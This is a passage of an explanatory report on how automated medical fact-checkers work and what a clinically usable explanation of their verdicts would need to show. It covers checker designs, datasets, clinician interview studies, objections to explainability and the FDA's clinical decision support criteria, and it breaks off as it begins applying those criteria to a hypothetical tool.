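# Explainability requirements for AI fact-checking in medicine: what a clinically usable reasoning path would need to show

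## How automated medical fact-checking works

Automated medical fact-checking uses software (the checker) to judge whether a statement about health (the claim) agrees with the evidence. The checker finds or receives evidence, compares the claim with it and returns a verdict, which is a label such as supported, refuted or not enough evidence. According to *HealthFC* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2023), researchers began building collections of health claims for this purpose around 2020, largely because of what people were posting online about COVID-19. Researchers have since begun to check chatbots' answers, another large source of unverified medical statements.

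*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a two-part checker with the claim "aspirin is safe for children with viral infections". The claim is false because aspirin taken during a viral illness can put a child at risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that damages the brain and liver. One part of the checker compared the claim with retrieved passages and put the probability that they supported it at 0.93, because the passages did not mention Reye's syndrome. The other part checked the claim against a database of medical facts and returned a support score of 0.05. The combined score was 0.18, and the checker correctly labelled the claim "not entailed".

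The label "not entailed" is also close to useless on its own. It covers both claims that the evidence contradicts, which call for a warning, and claims that the evidence doesn't address, which call for another search. It doesn't identify the danger, which passages or facts the checker used, or how strong they are. It also doesn't show that one of the checker's two parts scored the claim as almost certainly supported.

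### From claim to verdict

*Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the conventional account of the process in three stages: claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification. It is easier to think of five stages, because splitting a text into separate claims and writing a justification are also substantial tasks.

An automated fact-checker first selects claims to check. Most sentences in a newspaper or podcast are not worth checking, so software ranks them by "check-worthiness". *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese dataset of claims from language-model answers, judges this by popularity, public interest, impact and timeliness. *Combating Biomedical Misinformation through Multi-modal Claim Detection and Evidence-based Verification* (2025) uses a large language model to pick out checkable statements from articles, web pages and videos. This stage is unnecessary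 if a doctor types in a single sentence.

Checkers next split the text into atomic claims, each of which asserts one thing. A chatbot's answer to a parent may contain a dose, an age limit, a drug to avoid and advice on when to call a doctor, and a single verdict on the whole answer could hide a dangerous error among several correct statements. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, give the example of a sentence that contains two claims, that coronavirus droplets travel at least six feet and that they stay in the air for three hours. Many systems then rewrite each claim as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "aspirin", "is safe for", "children with viral infections". Triples are convenient for a computer, but they have no obvious place for much medical information, such as dose, duration or the child's age.

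*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks a chatbot's answers against the guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology. The system marks every claim about a particular patient as unverifiable, which is sensible because a guideline cannot show what is true of one person.

For the remaining claims, the checker retrieves evidence, often from PubMed, the main public index of biomedical papers. The system in *Combining Evidence and Reasoning for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Barone, Romano and colleagues, 2025) searches PubMed by shared words and by similarity of meaning, then passes up to three pieces of evidence to the next stage. In *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (Wang, Ma and Ni, 2026), a language model writes its own queries, with at most five searches and five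 papers per search. Both systems read only abstracts, so they miss any warning that appears only in the body of an article.

Deciding how long to keep searching is difficult. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a checker that searches authoritative websites only when its first judgement is uncertain. Together with splitting claims, this raised the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, by 6 points on a biomedical test set. But this rule would not have triggered a second search for the aspirin claim, because the text-comparing part of Ji and colleagues' system was wrong with high confidence.

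The last two stages are the verdict and the justification, and researchers disagree on how they fit together. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) treats justification as an extra step that belongs only to "explainable" fact-checking. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), the model produces the justification and the verdict in a single stage. Barone and colleagues put the justification first and use it to produce the verdict. The order matters because a justification can influence the verdict only if it is written first.

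### Three families of checker

Neural classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort new inputs into categories, are the oldest of the three main designs. VeriSci, a system built by Wadden and colleagues, works in three steps. First, it retrieves the abstracts whose distinctive words best match the claim. Then BERT, an older type of language model that does not generate text, scores each sentence and keeps those above a threshold. Finally, a second BERT model reads the selected sentences alongside the claim and chooses between supports, refutes and no information. The user sees the label and the selected sentences. When Wadden and colleagues tested VeriSci on 36 claims about COVID-19, experts judged the evidence plausible for 23. The researchers warn against using the system for any medical decision.

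Knowledge-graph checkers compare a claim with a graph of stored facts rather than with text. The graph's nodes are things such as drugs and diseases, and its edges are labelled relations between them. FAITH, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) present in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, uses a language model to turn an answer into triples, each made up of two entities and the relation between them. It looks up the entities in the Unified Medical Language System, which joins more than 200 medical vocabularies and so treats "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis" as the same thing. It then finds the shortest chain of edges between the two entities, called the evidence path, and converts it into a score between −1 and 1. If an entity has no match, FAITH labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it out of the score. The graph has 3.4 million concepts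 and more than 23 million relationships, but a checker that relies on a graph can only confirm or contradict claims using the facts somebody has put into it.

Most new work uses large language models that retrieve evidence and reason about it. Wang and colleagues describe a general move from classifying text to a "retrieve-then-verify" approach, in which the system looks for outside evidence before judging a claim. In their own system, BioCheck Agent, a language model does nearly the whole job. It searches for evidence, decides when it has enough and writes a report that ends in a verdict. In CER, a system by Barone and colleagues, the language model reads the evidence and gives reasons for an assessment, but a separate classifier makes the final decision because the team did not trust the language model's conclusions to follow from its own reasoning.

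These approaches overlap. FAITH needs a language model to extract its triples, and Ji and colleagues' system combines a text checker with a graph checker, a combination it needed to get the aspirin example right.

### The datasets behind the results

Developers train and test checkers on collections of claims with known labels. Three of these collections recur in the medical literature: PUBHEALTH, which Kotonya and Toni introduced in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (2020); SciFact, from Wadden and colleagues; and HealthFC, from Vladika and colleagues.

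| Dataset | Claims | Source of the claims | Labels | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUBHEALTH | 11,832 | Fact-checking sites, news agencies and a site that reviewed health news | True, false, mixture, unproven | Yes, text by journalists |
| SciFact | 1,409 | Sentences in research papers that cite other papers, which annotators rewrote as claims | Supports, refutes, no information | Evidence sentences only |
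| HealthFC | 750 | Readers' questions and news trends that the Austrian site Medizin Transparent investigated | Supported, refuted, not enough information, with a grade for strength of evidence | Yes, a paragraph of about 40 words |

SciFact and HealthFC labels measure different things. A SciFact label describes how a claim relates to one abstract. Wadden and colleagues chose this approach because deciding whether a scientific claim is true overall would take a systematic review by a team of experts. HealthFC comes closer to that standard. A team from Cochrane Austria, part of an international charity that reviews medical research, produced its verdicts. "Not enough information" usually means that the team searched and found no relevant studies, or only poor ones. HealthFC gives this verdict for 423 of its 750 claims. BioCheck Agent can answer only "supported" or "refuted", so it cannot classify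 more than half of the HealthFC claims correctly.

PUBHEALTH's explanations also need some care. (Joseph and colleagues mistakenly list the dataset as having none in their comparison of datasets.) Kotonya and Toni assumed that headlines from Associated Press and Reuters were true, and these account for 4,103 of the 6,176 claims labelled true. The explanation for such a claim is a summary of the news story. For the headline "Families tell U.S. lawmakers of heparin deaths", it retells a man's testimony about losing his wife and son to tainted heparin. This confirms that the hearing took place but offers no evidence about the drug. A model trained to imitate such explanations is therefore partly learning to summarise news.

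### Verdict, sources, justification and reasoning path

Outputs called "explanations" differ a good deal in what they let a reader do. The verdict on the aspirin claim is a single word, "refuted", which a doctor can accept or ignore.

A list of sources gives the doctor documents to read, perhaps a guideline on fever in children and two abstracts, but the doctor still has to work out which sentence matters and whether it bears on the claim. A model can also invent evidence. To discourage this, Wang and colleagues penalised their model during training whenever it cited a PubMed record it had not retrieved or quoted a sentence that did not match the abstract. On SciFact, their full training scheme lowered the rate of invented evidence by 19.63%.

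A justification is an argument in prose, such as "Aspirin can lead to Reye's syndrome in children with viral infections, so the claim is false." This is far more helpful than a verdict alone. The argument may be right, but it may also skip a step or use none of the evidence the checker retrieved. It also may not reflect what produced the verdict. Researchers call a justification faithful if it does. In CER, the language model writes the argument and the classifier picks the label, and the design does not ensure that the argument supports the label.

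A reasoning path lists, in order, the steps from the claim through the evidence to the verdict. For aspirin, it might run as follows:

1. The claim concerns a drug (aspirin), a group of patients (children with a viral infection) and a property (safety).
2. A named guideline, in a quoted sentence, advises against aspirin for this group because of Reye's syndrome.
3. A drug that carries such a warning for a group is not "safe" for that group in the ordinary sense of the word.
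4. The evidence therefore refutes the claim.

A doctor who doubts the verdict can now say where it went wrong. The guideline in step 2 may cover only certain infections, for example, or only children under a certain age. A verdict alone gives the doctor no steps to check, and the weak step may be missing from a justification.

Several current systems provide parts of a usable reasoning path. BioCheck Agent's report has separate sections for supporting and refuting evidence, each entry with a PubMed number and a word-for-word quotation, followed by a summary and a conclusion. The cardiology system attaches a verdict, a cited passage and a rationale to every claim, and a reader can trace each correction back to the claim that prompted it. FAITH displays the chain of edges it follows through a database, but that chain does not necessarily give a reason for its assessment.

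### Who uses these tools in 2026

Joseph and colleagues wrote in 2025 that automated checkers, which take in a medical claim and return a verdict without human involvement, "remain largely unused", partly because the claims are often too vague for any trial to settle. The systems described so far are research projects. The one closest to a clinician's needs, the cardiology checker of November 2026, is an experiment that checks answers generated for that purpose.

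Editors have made the most progress with automated fact-checking, by automating less of it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, makes software that monitors news, broadcasts and social media for claims worth checking and spots repeats of claims it has already checked. The software once located the vaccine misinformation in a two-hour podcast. According to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025), more than 40 organisations in 30 countries use the tools daily. The charity never asks a model whether a claim is true, because it says no model could answer reliably. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Full Fact still describes the checking itself as the work of expert journalists.

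Products for clinicians and the public tend to handle one part of the fact-checking process. OpenEvidence, whose AI tool answers clinical questions, added a feature in July 2026 that grades the quality of medical literature, as Pennic reported in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (2026). The feature improves the list of sources, but the doctor still has to check the claim. HypeCheck, from the medical publisher 2 Minute Medicine (2026), is closer to a true fact-checker because it compares health news with PubMed studies for a general audience. Patients mostly encounter chatbots whose developers promise good sources from the start. Apple's study app, which ABC News covered in November in *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026), is supposed to answer only from trusted medical research.

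Checkers can also run during a model's training, where no doctor or patient sees them. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) uses one to label a medical language model's claims as supported, refuted or uncertain, in order to discourage invention. Physicians sometimes still check chatbots already in public use by hand. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder put 37 questions to the US government's system and judged the answers herself.

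## Why clinicians ask for the reasons behind a verdict

A doctor who reads the verdict "refuted" still has to decide what to do for a patient. The case for giving that doctor reasons as well as a verdict runs like this:

1. The clinician answers for the decision.
2. A verdict about people in general may not fit this patient.
3. Reasons let the clinician find the step that fails, whether in the evidence or in its application to the patient.
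4. So a clinician cannot responsibly use a verdict that comes without reasons.

Doctors often prescribe aspirin to children with Kawasaki disease, which inflames the blood vessels, to prevent clots in the arteries of the heart. Suppose one of these children catches flu, and an AI fact-checker refutes the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The verdict is correct, but it doesn't tell the doctor whether to stop the aspirin. If the checker also names Reye's syndrome and quotes the guideline that warns of it, the doctor can weigh the risk of Reye's against the risk of clots and see whether the guideline makes an exception.

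The premises show that reasons are useful, but they don't establish the conclusion that reasons are necessary. A doctor might instead rely on a checker's track record, much as doctors rely on blood tests without asking how the laboratory's machines work. Most of the objections concern this gap.

### Who answers for the decision

Clinicians mostly assume that responsibility rests with them. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 UK clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The clinicians broadly agreed that patients want to know that a clinician, rather than a computer, is responsible for their care.

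It is less clear who should be held responsible when the software itself is wrong. *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* (Szabo, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the questions clinicians and technical experts should discuss. By 2026 it had become a lobbying fight. On 18 August the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for views on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, and it received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article by the regulatory society RAPS. Groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices, as Vaidya reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026).

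The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers, AI developers and healthcare systems, among others, warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly judged rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It supported assessing devices by how independently they act and how much a wrong output would matter. It also wanted clinician oversight to be central to the design of the rules, which would presumably leave doctors with much of the checking.

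If the provider groups win, a developer might answer for a checker that misquotes a guideline, but the doctor would still answer for applying an accurate quotation to the wrong child. So the premise still holds, but more narrowly. A record of the evidence would also help establish who made the error, though this could work against doctors. The provider groups' argument depends on doctors being poorly placed to evaluate the tools, and it is weaker when a tool displays a guideline that the doctor could have read.

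Answering for a decision also involves explaining it to the patient. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, accept that if AI systems became more accurate than doctors, doctors would be professionally obliged to follow them. But they worry that doctors who cannot understand a system's procedures cannot share its reasons with patients or deliberate with them. Some of the UK clinicians doubted that patients want this, and one told Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues that explanations nearly always made patients more anxious.

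### Fitting the evidence to the patient

A general verdict may not fit a particular patient. In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, Basile, Villaschi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model trained mainly on data from affluent people that underestimates heart risk in ethnic minorities. Models also go out of date as guidelines and treatments change.

Those problems arise even with software that reads the patient's data. A fact-checker usually has no information about the patient. It checks a claim about children with viral infections, and someone else has to work out whether the evidence covers a particular child. The premise is therefore stronger for fact-checkers than for the diagnostic models that most of the debate has been about.

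A helpful reason must be specific enough to apply to the patient. "Aspirin is dangerous for children" does not help a doctor treating a child with Kawasaki disease. The doctor needs to know which children the guideline covers, what dose it refers to and how common the harm is. A checker that reduces the claim to a triple may discard those details before it starts checking.

### Finding the faulty step

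A junior doctor in the ECG interviews described a monitor that had printed "STEMI", a serious type of heart attack, above a recording in which the doctor could see no sign of one. "I was terrified," the doctor said. The printout gave no reasons, so the doctor couldn't tell whether the monitor was wrong or had detected something the doctor had missed. If the monitor had marked the part of the trace its verdict was based on, the doctor could have looked there.

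*Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a rapid literature review, describes ten studies that connect trust with a system's ability to explain its output. Two of them found that explanations become more important when the AI and the clinician may disagree.

The reasons have to contain something a clinician can check. Physicians who assessed language models' diagnoses for *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) complained that the reasoning often lacked enough evidence. The paper suggests a summary panel with the proposed diagnosis, the main evidence for it and the evidence against it. The evidence against it is particularly useful for finding mistakes, since a system can often produce plenty of support for a wrong conclusion.

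Even if reasons let clinicians find the faulty step, experiments have given mixed results on whether busy clinicians actually find it.

### What clinicians and fact-checkers say they want

Researchers have mostly studied clinicians' wish for explanations through small sets of interviews. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive care clinicians had to imagine an alarm predicting that a patient was about to have a cardiac arrest they had not suspected. The emergency clinicians had to imagine a patient who looked well but whom the software ranked as high risk.

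The clinicians said overall accuracy was not enough. They wanted to know which of the patient's measurements had driven the prediction, how certain the prediction was, and what the model had not taken into account, such as part of the patient's history. They saw explanations largely as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They could accept a less accurate model if it was clear why it fell short. They had little use for examples of similar patients, a type of explanation popular among researchers, because they would have no time to study them in an emergency.

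In more recent interviews, however, most of the 23 clinicians who spoke to Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues had no strong wish to know how an algorithm reached its answer, provided that its accuracy was high. One emergency doctor, who already felt overwhelmed with information, said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less." This is the best evidence against the clinicians' case for explanations, but it has limits. The clinicians were discussing future systems whose accuracy they could take as given, and most of them distrusted the systems they had. The researchers also defined explainability as a person's ability to fully understand every step by which an algorithm produces its output, a standard few doctors apply to any instrument.

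Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same warning, and in one case only one of them identified the vital sign that had set off the alarm. The clinicians were not much troubled by this. Six said, in effect, that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. They thought explanations were most useful for complex patients, for junior staff and for a tool that was still new to them. These clinicians tolerated poor explanations, but every prediction they saw was correct, so the study cannot show how much they would miss a good explanation when a prediction is wrong.

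Clinicians also care about the form of an explanation. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, asked 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff to compare three explanations of one predicted risk. Most preferred a chart of how much each laboratory value had contributed. They also valued a display of what changes would alter the prediction, but found a short "if-then" rule too superficial. None of the three fully met their needs, and the researchers suggest a quick overview with more detail for those who want it.

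Doctors who already use language models tend to check the sources. Primary care physicians interviewed in the United States and the Netherlands for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* judged how reliable a model's references were. One Dutch doctor chose a particular chatbot because it gave sources. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a trainee general practitioner in Germany said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The trainees typically formed their own view first and then used a model to challenge it.

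For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professional fact-checkers from five continents for an hour each in the summer of 2024. Nine wanted tools to explain their process, nine wanted to verify the output and nine wanted enough detail to repeat the check themselves. The detail they needed included the sources the tool had consulted, the search terms it had used and its reasons for choosing one piece of evidence over another. They preferred primary sources, such as official records and original data, to news articles about them.

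Eight also wanted a tool to explain its uncertainty rather than give only a percentage. One asked what the difference was between 65 and 74 per cent confidence. Another said that a bare score would make him more sceptical, but that "I'm only 70% sure because" would be very useful if a real reason followed, such as that a report's author had often had papers retracted. They also wanted the tool to say what evidence was missing, so that they could ask an expert for it.

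The ten fact-checkers disagreed about faithfulness, which only three of them raised. Some would accept a clear explanation that they could pass on to readers, even if the software did not work that way. Others feared that a tool might generate a false account of its method. None of the ten was a clinician, and a journalist with a day to spend on an article can use far more detail than a doctor between appointments.

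The samples in these studies are small, and nobody was judging a medical fact-checker, but the clinicians' answers are less contradictory than they look. These clinicians are much less interested in how the software works than in evidence that its answer is right. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI to Promote Health Care Professional Acceptance and Use*, a systematic review, found a similar pattern in the wider literature. Of the 16 qualitative articles on explainability it examined, 14 stressed explanations that come after the output, while only four raised concerns about the explainability of the model itself.

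### The objection that medicine already does without explanations

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues that medicine has never insisted on this sort of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. Careful testing justifies these treatments. Theories about mechanisms are often wrong, and doctors who trusted them have sometimes harmed patients. If tests show that an opaque system is more accurate than one we understand, choosing the one we understand could lead to avoidable deaths.

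Besides its mechanism, doctors know aspirin's dose, its side effects and which patients should avoid it. This knowledge lets them fit the drug to a patient. A verdict without reasons gives them no comparable information for applying it to a patient.

London's argument also applies much less to fact-checkers than to diagnostic models. He is mainly concerned with a demanding kind of explanation that links a recommendation to causes in the body, and a fact-checker rarely needs one. Researchers connected aspirin with Reye's syndrome by comparing children who developed the disease with children who did not, and the mechanism remains uncertain. To refute the claim about aspirin, a checker needs to show those studies or a guideline that relies on them. If testing is what justifies medical claims, as London holds, then the test results are the right reasons to show, and they are already public.

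Testing the checker thoroughly, as the rest of the objection proposes, would not show a doctor which of its verdicts are wrong. If it is right about 95% of claims, a doctor who consults it on 40 should expect about two wrong verdicts. Tonekaboni and colleagues make the same point about predictive models, which can do well on average and still make serious errors about individuals. London could answer that a good drug also fails some patients, and nobody can say in advance which. But doctors can often do no better with a drug, whereas they can examine a checker's verdict by reading the sentence it quotes.

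A model that diagnoses disease from the pixels of a scan may have no sentence of evidence for a doctor to read, and requiring one might mean accepting a worse model. A fact-checker that retrieves evidence already has that sentence, and showing it takes some screen space and some of the doctor's time.

### The objection that reliability is enough

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer a more developed theory of why a track record can replace transparency, which they call computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm reliably produces correct results, even if nobody can follow how. Evidence of reliability can come from formal testing, checks that small changes do not upset the results, the algorithm's history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They also doubt that transparency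 solves the problem, because if a second program explains the first, we need some reason to trust the second.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find part of this persuasive but point to a gap between being justified in believing something and being justified in acting on it. In the case of the child with Kawasaki disease, the doctor can be entirely justified in believing that the checker's verdict is true and still not know whether to stop the aspirin. Durán and Jongsma do not claim otherwise, as their critics acknowledge. Their *Response to our reviewers* lists, among the reviewers' common worries, that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

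Medical fact-checkers also have not earned this kind of trust in practice. Clinicians have barely used them, so the tools have almost no clinical track record. Developers have tested them mostly on collections of claims whose labels often mean something narrower than "true" or "false". A good score on common claims about vitamins is weak evidence of accuracy on rare drug interactions, and new trials can overturn a verdict that was right last year.

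Systems that score well on tests may also perform less well when people use them. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes a study in which Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. Participants who had help from a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources. Users left out information and did not always follow good advice, and models misinterpreted users' input. The 2026 paper concludes that evidence of a system's medical knowledge is not enough to justify letting it guide patients on its own.

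The objection does show, however, that the clinicians overstate part of their case. A doctor can responsibly use a bare verdict as a prompt to look something up, just as an unexplained alarm can be a reason to examine the patient. And if a checker develops a long, well-documented record on a certain type of claim, it may be reasonable to accept its verdicts on that type without reading the evidence each time. For now, though, a doctor can't responsibly change a treatment based only on the word "refuted".

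### The objection that explanations reassure without informing

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current methods cannot reliably explain a model's decision about a single patient, and that thorough validation would protect patients better. Other critics argued the same year that enthusiasts for explainable AI in health care had exaggerated its benefits and neglected its drawbacks. They were criticizing post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has reached its verdict. These explanations approximate what the model did and may be wrong. Heatmaps on medical scans are the best-known example.

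An explanation can make a doctor more confident without making them better informed. Rahman and colleagues note that post-hoc explanations can change with trivial changes in the input and can make an incorrect prediction seem convincing. Developers often haven't checked the quality of their explanations. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 cardiac studies, almost half of which did not evaluate their explanations. Only 11% used feedback from healthcare professionals.

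*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review from September 2026, argues that this complaint is about bad explanations and that better ones would meet it. It calls for explanations that identify the supporting evidence, communicate uncertainty, disclose limitations and relate the result to the immediate decision, and it warns against treating them as a "decorative layer". Explanations from diagnostic models do not yet fully meet this standard, because it is hard to confirm that a model's output depended on a given patch of a scan.

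Suppose an AI fact-checker quotes a guideline to dispute the claim that aspirin is safe for a child. A doctor can open the guideline and check that it contains the quoted sentence. If it does, the sentence is a reason to doubt the claim, even if it isn't what produced the verdict. But the process by which the language model chose that guideline over other documents, and decided that it outweighed them, is still as opaque as an AI diagnosis from a scan.

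That opacity can lead to false reassurance. In Ji and colleagues' aspirin example, the problem was that none of the retrieved passages mentioned Reye's syndrome. If the checker had shown those passages to a doctor, the quotations and references could all have been accurate, and the doctor would have found nothing wrong with them. To catch the mistake, a doctor would have to see what the checker had searched for and what it had failed to find. What the fact-checkers asked for is much closer to this than to a list of supporting quotations.

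## What health regulators require developers to show

People use the word "explainability" for three different things that a regulator might require of a developer.

Transparency about the product covers facts that are the same for every user, such as what the software is for, what data its developers used and how well it performed in tests. The manual for a medical fact-checker might state that the software searches only PubMed abstracts and that nobody has tested it on claims about children.

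A reviewable basis lets the user judge a single output. For a check of the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections, it would include the guideline, its sentence about Reye's syndrome and the ages it applies to.

An explanation of the model's inner workings describes how the model computed its verdict on a particular claim. It might identify which retrieved passages led a language model to answer "refuted".

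A developer can supply one of these without the others, for example by quoting the right guideline without knowing why the model chose it. US device rules mainly cover the reviewable basis, while the EU's AI Act and the US rules for health-record software mainly cover transparency. European law also gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. None of these rules requires a full account of a model's inner workings.

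### The US exemption for software that clinicians can check

The FDA gives the most detailed official description of a reviewable basis for a recommendation, as a condition that software must meet to avoid regulation as a medical device. In December 2016, Congress changed the legal definition of a medical device to exclude some software that helps clinicians make decisions, so the FDA does not oversee that software as a device. A US developer who would rather not show clinicians the basis for a recommendation can still bring the software to market, but may first need the FDA's clearance or approval.

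Software has to meet four criteria to qualify for the exemption:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as an ECG.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record, a guideline or a peer-reviewed study.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
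4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The criteria are law, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. This guidance, which replaced the 2022 version in January, is not binding, and developers may satisfy the criteria in other ways.

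The FDA reads criterion 3 as covering software that informs a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it. A ranked list of treatments qualifies, but a specific instruction does not. When only one option is clinically appropriate, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements, provided the software meets the other criteria.

Criterion 4 is about what the developer intends, so a tool could meet it even if busy clinicians accepted every recommendation without reading the evidence. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their design works.

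### What the FDA recommends under criterion 4

The FDA recommends that developers give clinicians four kinds of information:

- The intended use, including which professionals and which patients the software is for.
- The medical information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it has to be.
- A plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the software. This includes the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can see whether the data represent their own patients and for which groups the software is untested or unreliable.
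- Relevant facts about the individual patient, together with what is known and unknown, such as missing or corrupted data.

Only the last of these has to accompany each output. The others can go in the labelling, which a developer could write once and leave in a manual, so much of criterion 4 is transparency about the product.

The FDA says developers should describe the underlying sources in plain language, even if the software is complex or proprietary. Clinicians should be able to identify and obtain those sources, for example through a guideline's date or version. To avoid overload, the most relevant information should come first, with more detail available on request. Haas and colleagues suggested much the same arrangement after interviewing heart specialists.

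The agency asks for much less about inner workings. Its examples of a "general approach" include a meta-analysis, an expert panel and "AI/ML techniques", and a doctor can learn very little about a particular verdict from these descriptions. The agency adds that clinicians will find it helpful to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to a guideline's criteria. This is straightforward for software that follows written rules, but a language model has no comparable list to display.

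One of the FDA's examples comes closer to requiring an explanation of the model. It describes software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm that its developers trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The software fails criterion 4 because clinicians cannot tell what information it takes from the record, lack details about the training and validation data, and cannot understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". For an opaque model, supplying those variables might require a post-hoc explanation, the type that critics of explainable AI distrust most. The FDA does not set a test for whether such an explanation is accurate.

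### The cancer-drug example

The FDA's most useful example for the designer of a fact-checker is software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient. The software searches a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographics, then analyses the reported outcomes. Like a fact-checker, it retrieves published evidence and draws a conclusion from it. The FDA says it would meet criterion 4 because of what it shows the oncologist.

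The guidance also describes a nearly identical example that ranks depression treatments in the same way but fails. FDA examples are brief and may not mention every feature, but the comparison shows what the agency accepts and what it does not.

| Information for the clinician | Cancer drugs: meets criterion 4 | Depression treatments: fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, user and patients | Given | Given |
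| Patient data that the software used | Given | Given |
| How the software's studies were selected | Given | Not mentioned |
| Full reports of the studies | Clearly identified | Not available to the user |
| Strength of each study | Brief summary | Not mentioned |
| Studies that best match the patient | Identified | Not identified |
| Warnings from the drug's labelling | Given | Not given |

The summary of a study's strength might include the number of patients, the outcomes measured, whether researchers assigned treatments at random and what they compared the treatment with. BioCheck Agent's quotations and PubMed numbers cover part of the table. From these alone, a doctor could not tell why the system chose these papers, how strong the studies are or whether their patients resemble the doctor's own.

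The last row would have exposed the mistake in Ji and colleagues' aspirin example. US aspirin packaging carries a warning about Reye's syndrome, so a checker that always displayed the labelling for any drug in a claim would have shown the doctor that warning, regardless of what its search had missed.

The FDA is less clear about what access to a "full report" means. The cancer software identifies the reports, while the depression software fails because it does not make them available. A PubMed number identifies a paper, but the paper may be behind a paywall. If the checker reads only the abstract, as BioCheck Agent and CER do, the doctor could also open the full report and find a limitation that the verdict did not take into account.

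In both examples, the FDA also assumes that the developer knows which studies the software relied on. That is reasonable for a program that calculates a ranking from a database, but a language model may cite a study that had no influence on its verdict. The FDA doesn't say how a developer should rule this out.

### Why urgent uses fail

Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet criterion 4, however good its evidence is, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the evidence. The FDA connects this with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, which it says gets worse when people have to act quickly. The bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss something because the software did not prompt them.

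Small changes in intended use can change a product's legal status. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events can be exempt from device requirements. But it fails criterion 4 if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, according to Faruq and Deoras (2026) in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the FDA. The agency similarly distinguishes chronic back pain from acute back pain after an injury, and it also considers a sepsis alarm a device.

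The FDA moved urgency from criterion 3 in its 2022 guidance to criterion 4 in the 2026 version. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the overall approach has not changed and the agency still has not defined "time critical". A developer has to guess from the examples whether a decision that must be made within an hour would count.

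The rule on urgency also shows that the FDA is willing to forgo device review when clinicians can check the evidence themselves, but reserves the right to examine the product when they can't. This partly accommodates London's argument that careful testing can justify using an opaque tool, since a developer can sell one by going through device regulation. But a good test record does not by itself satisfy criterion 4.

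### Applying the criteria to a clinician's fact-checker

The FDA's examples don't include a medical fact-checker, so applying the criteria to one requires some inference. Suppose a developer sells hospital doctors a tool that checks typed claims against guidelines and PubMed.

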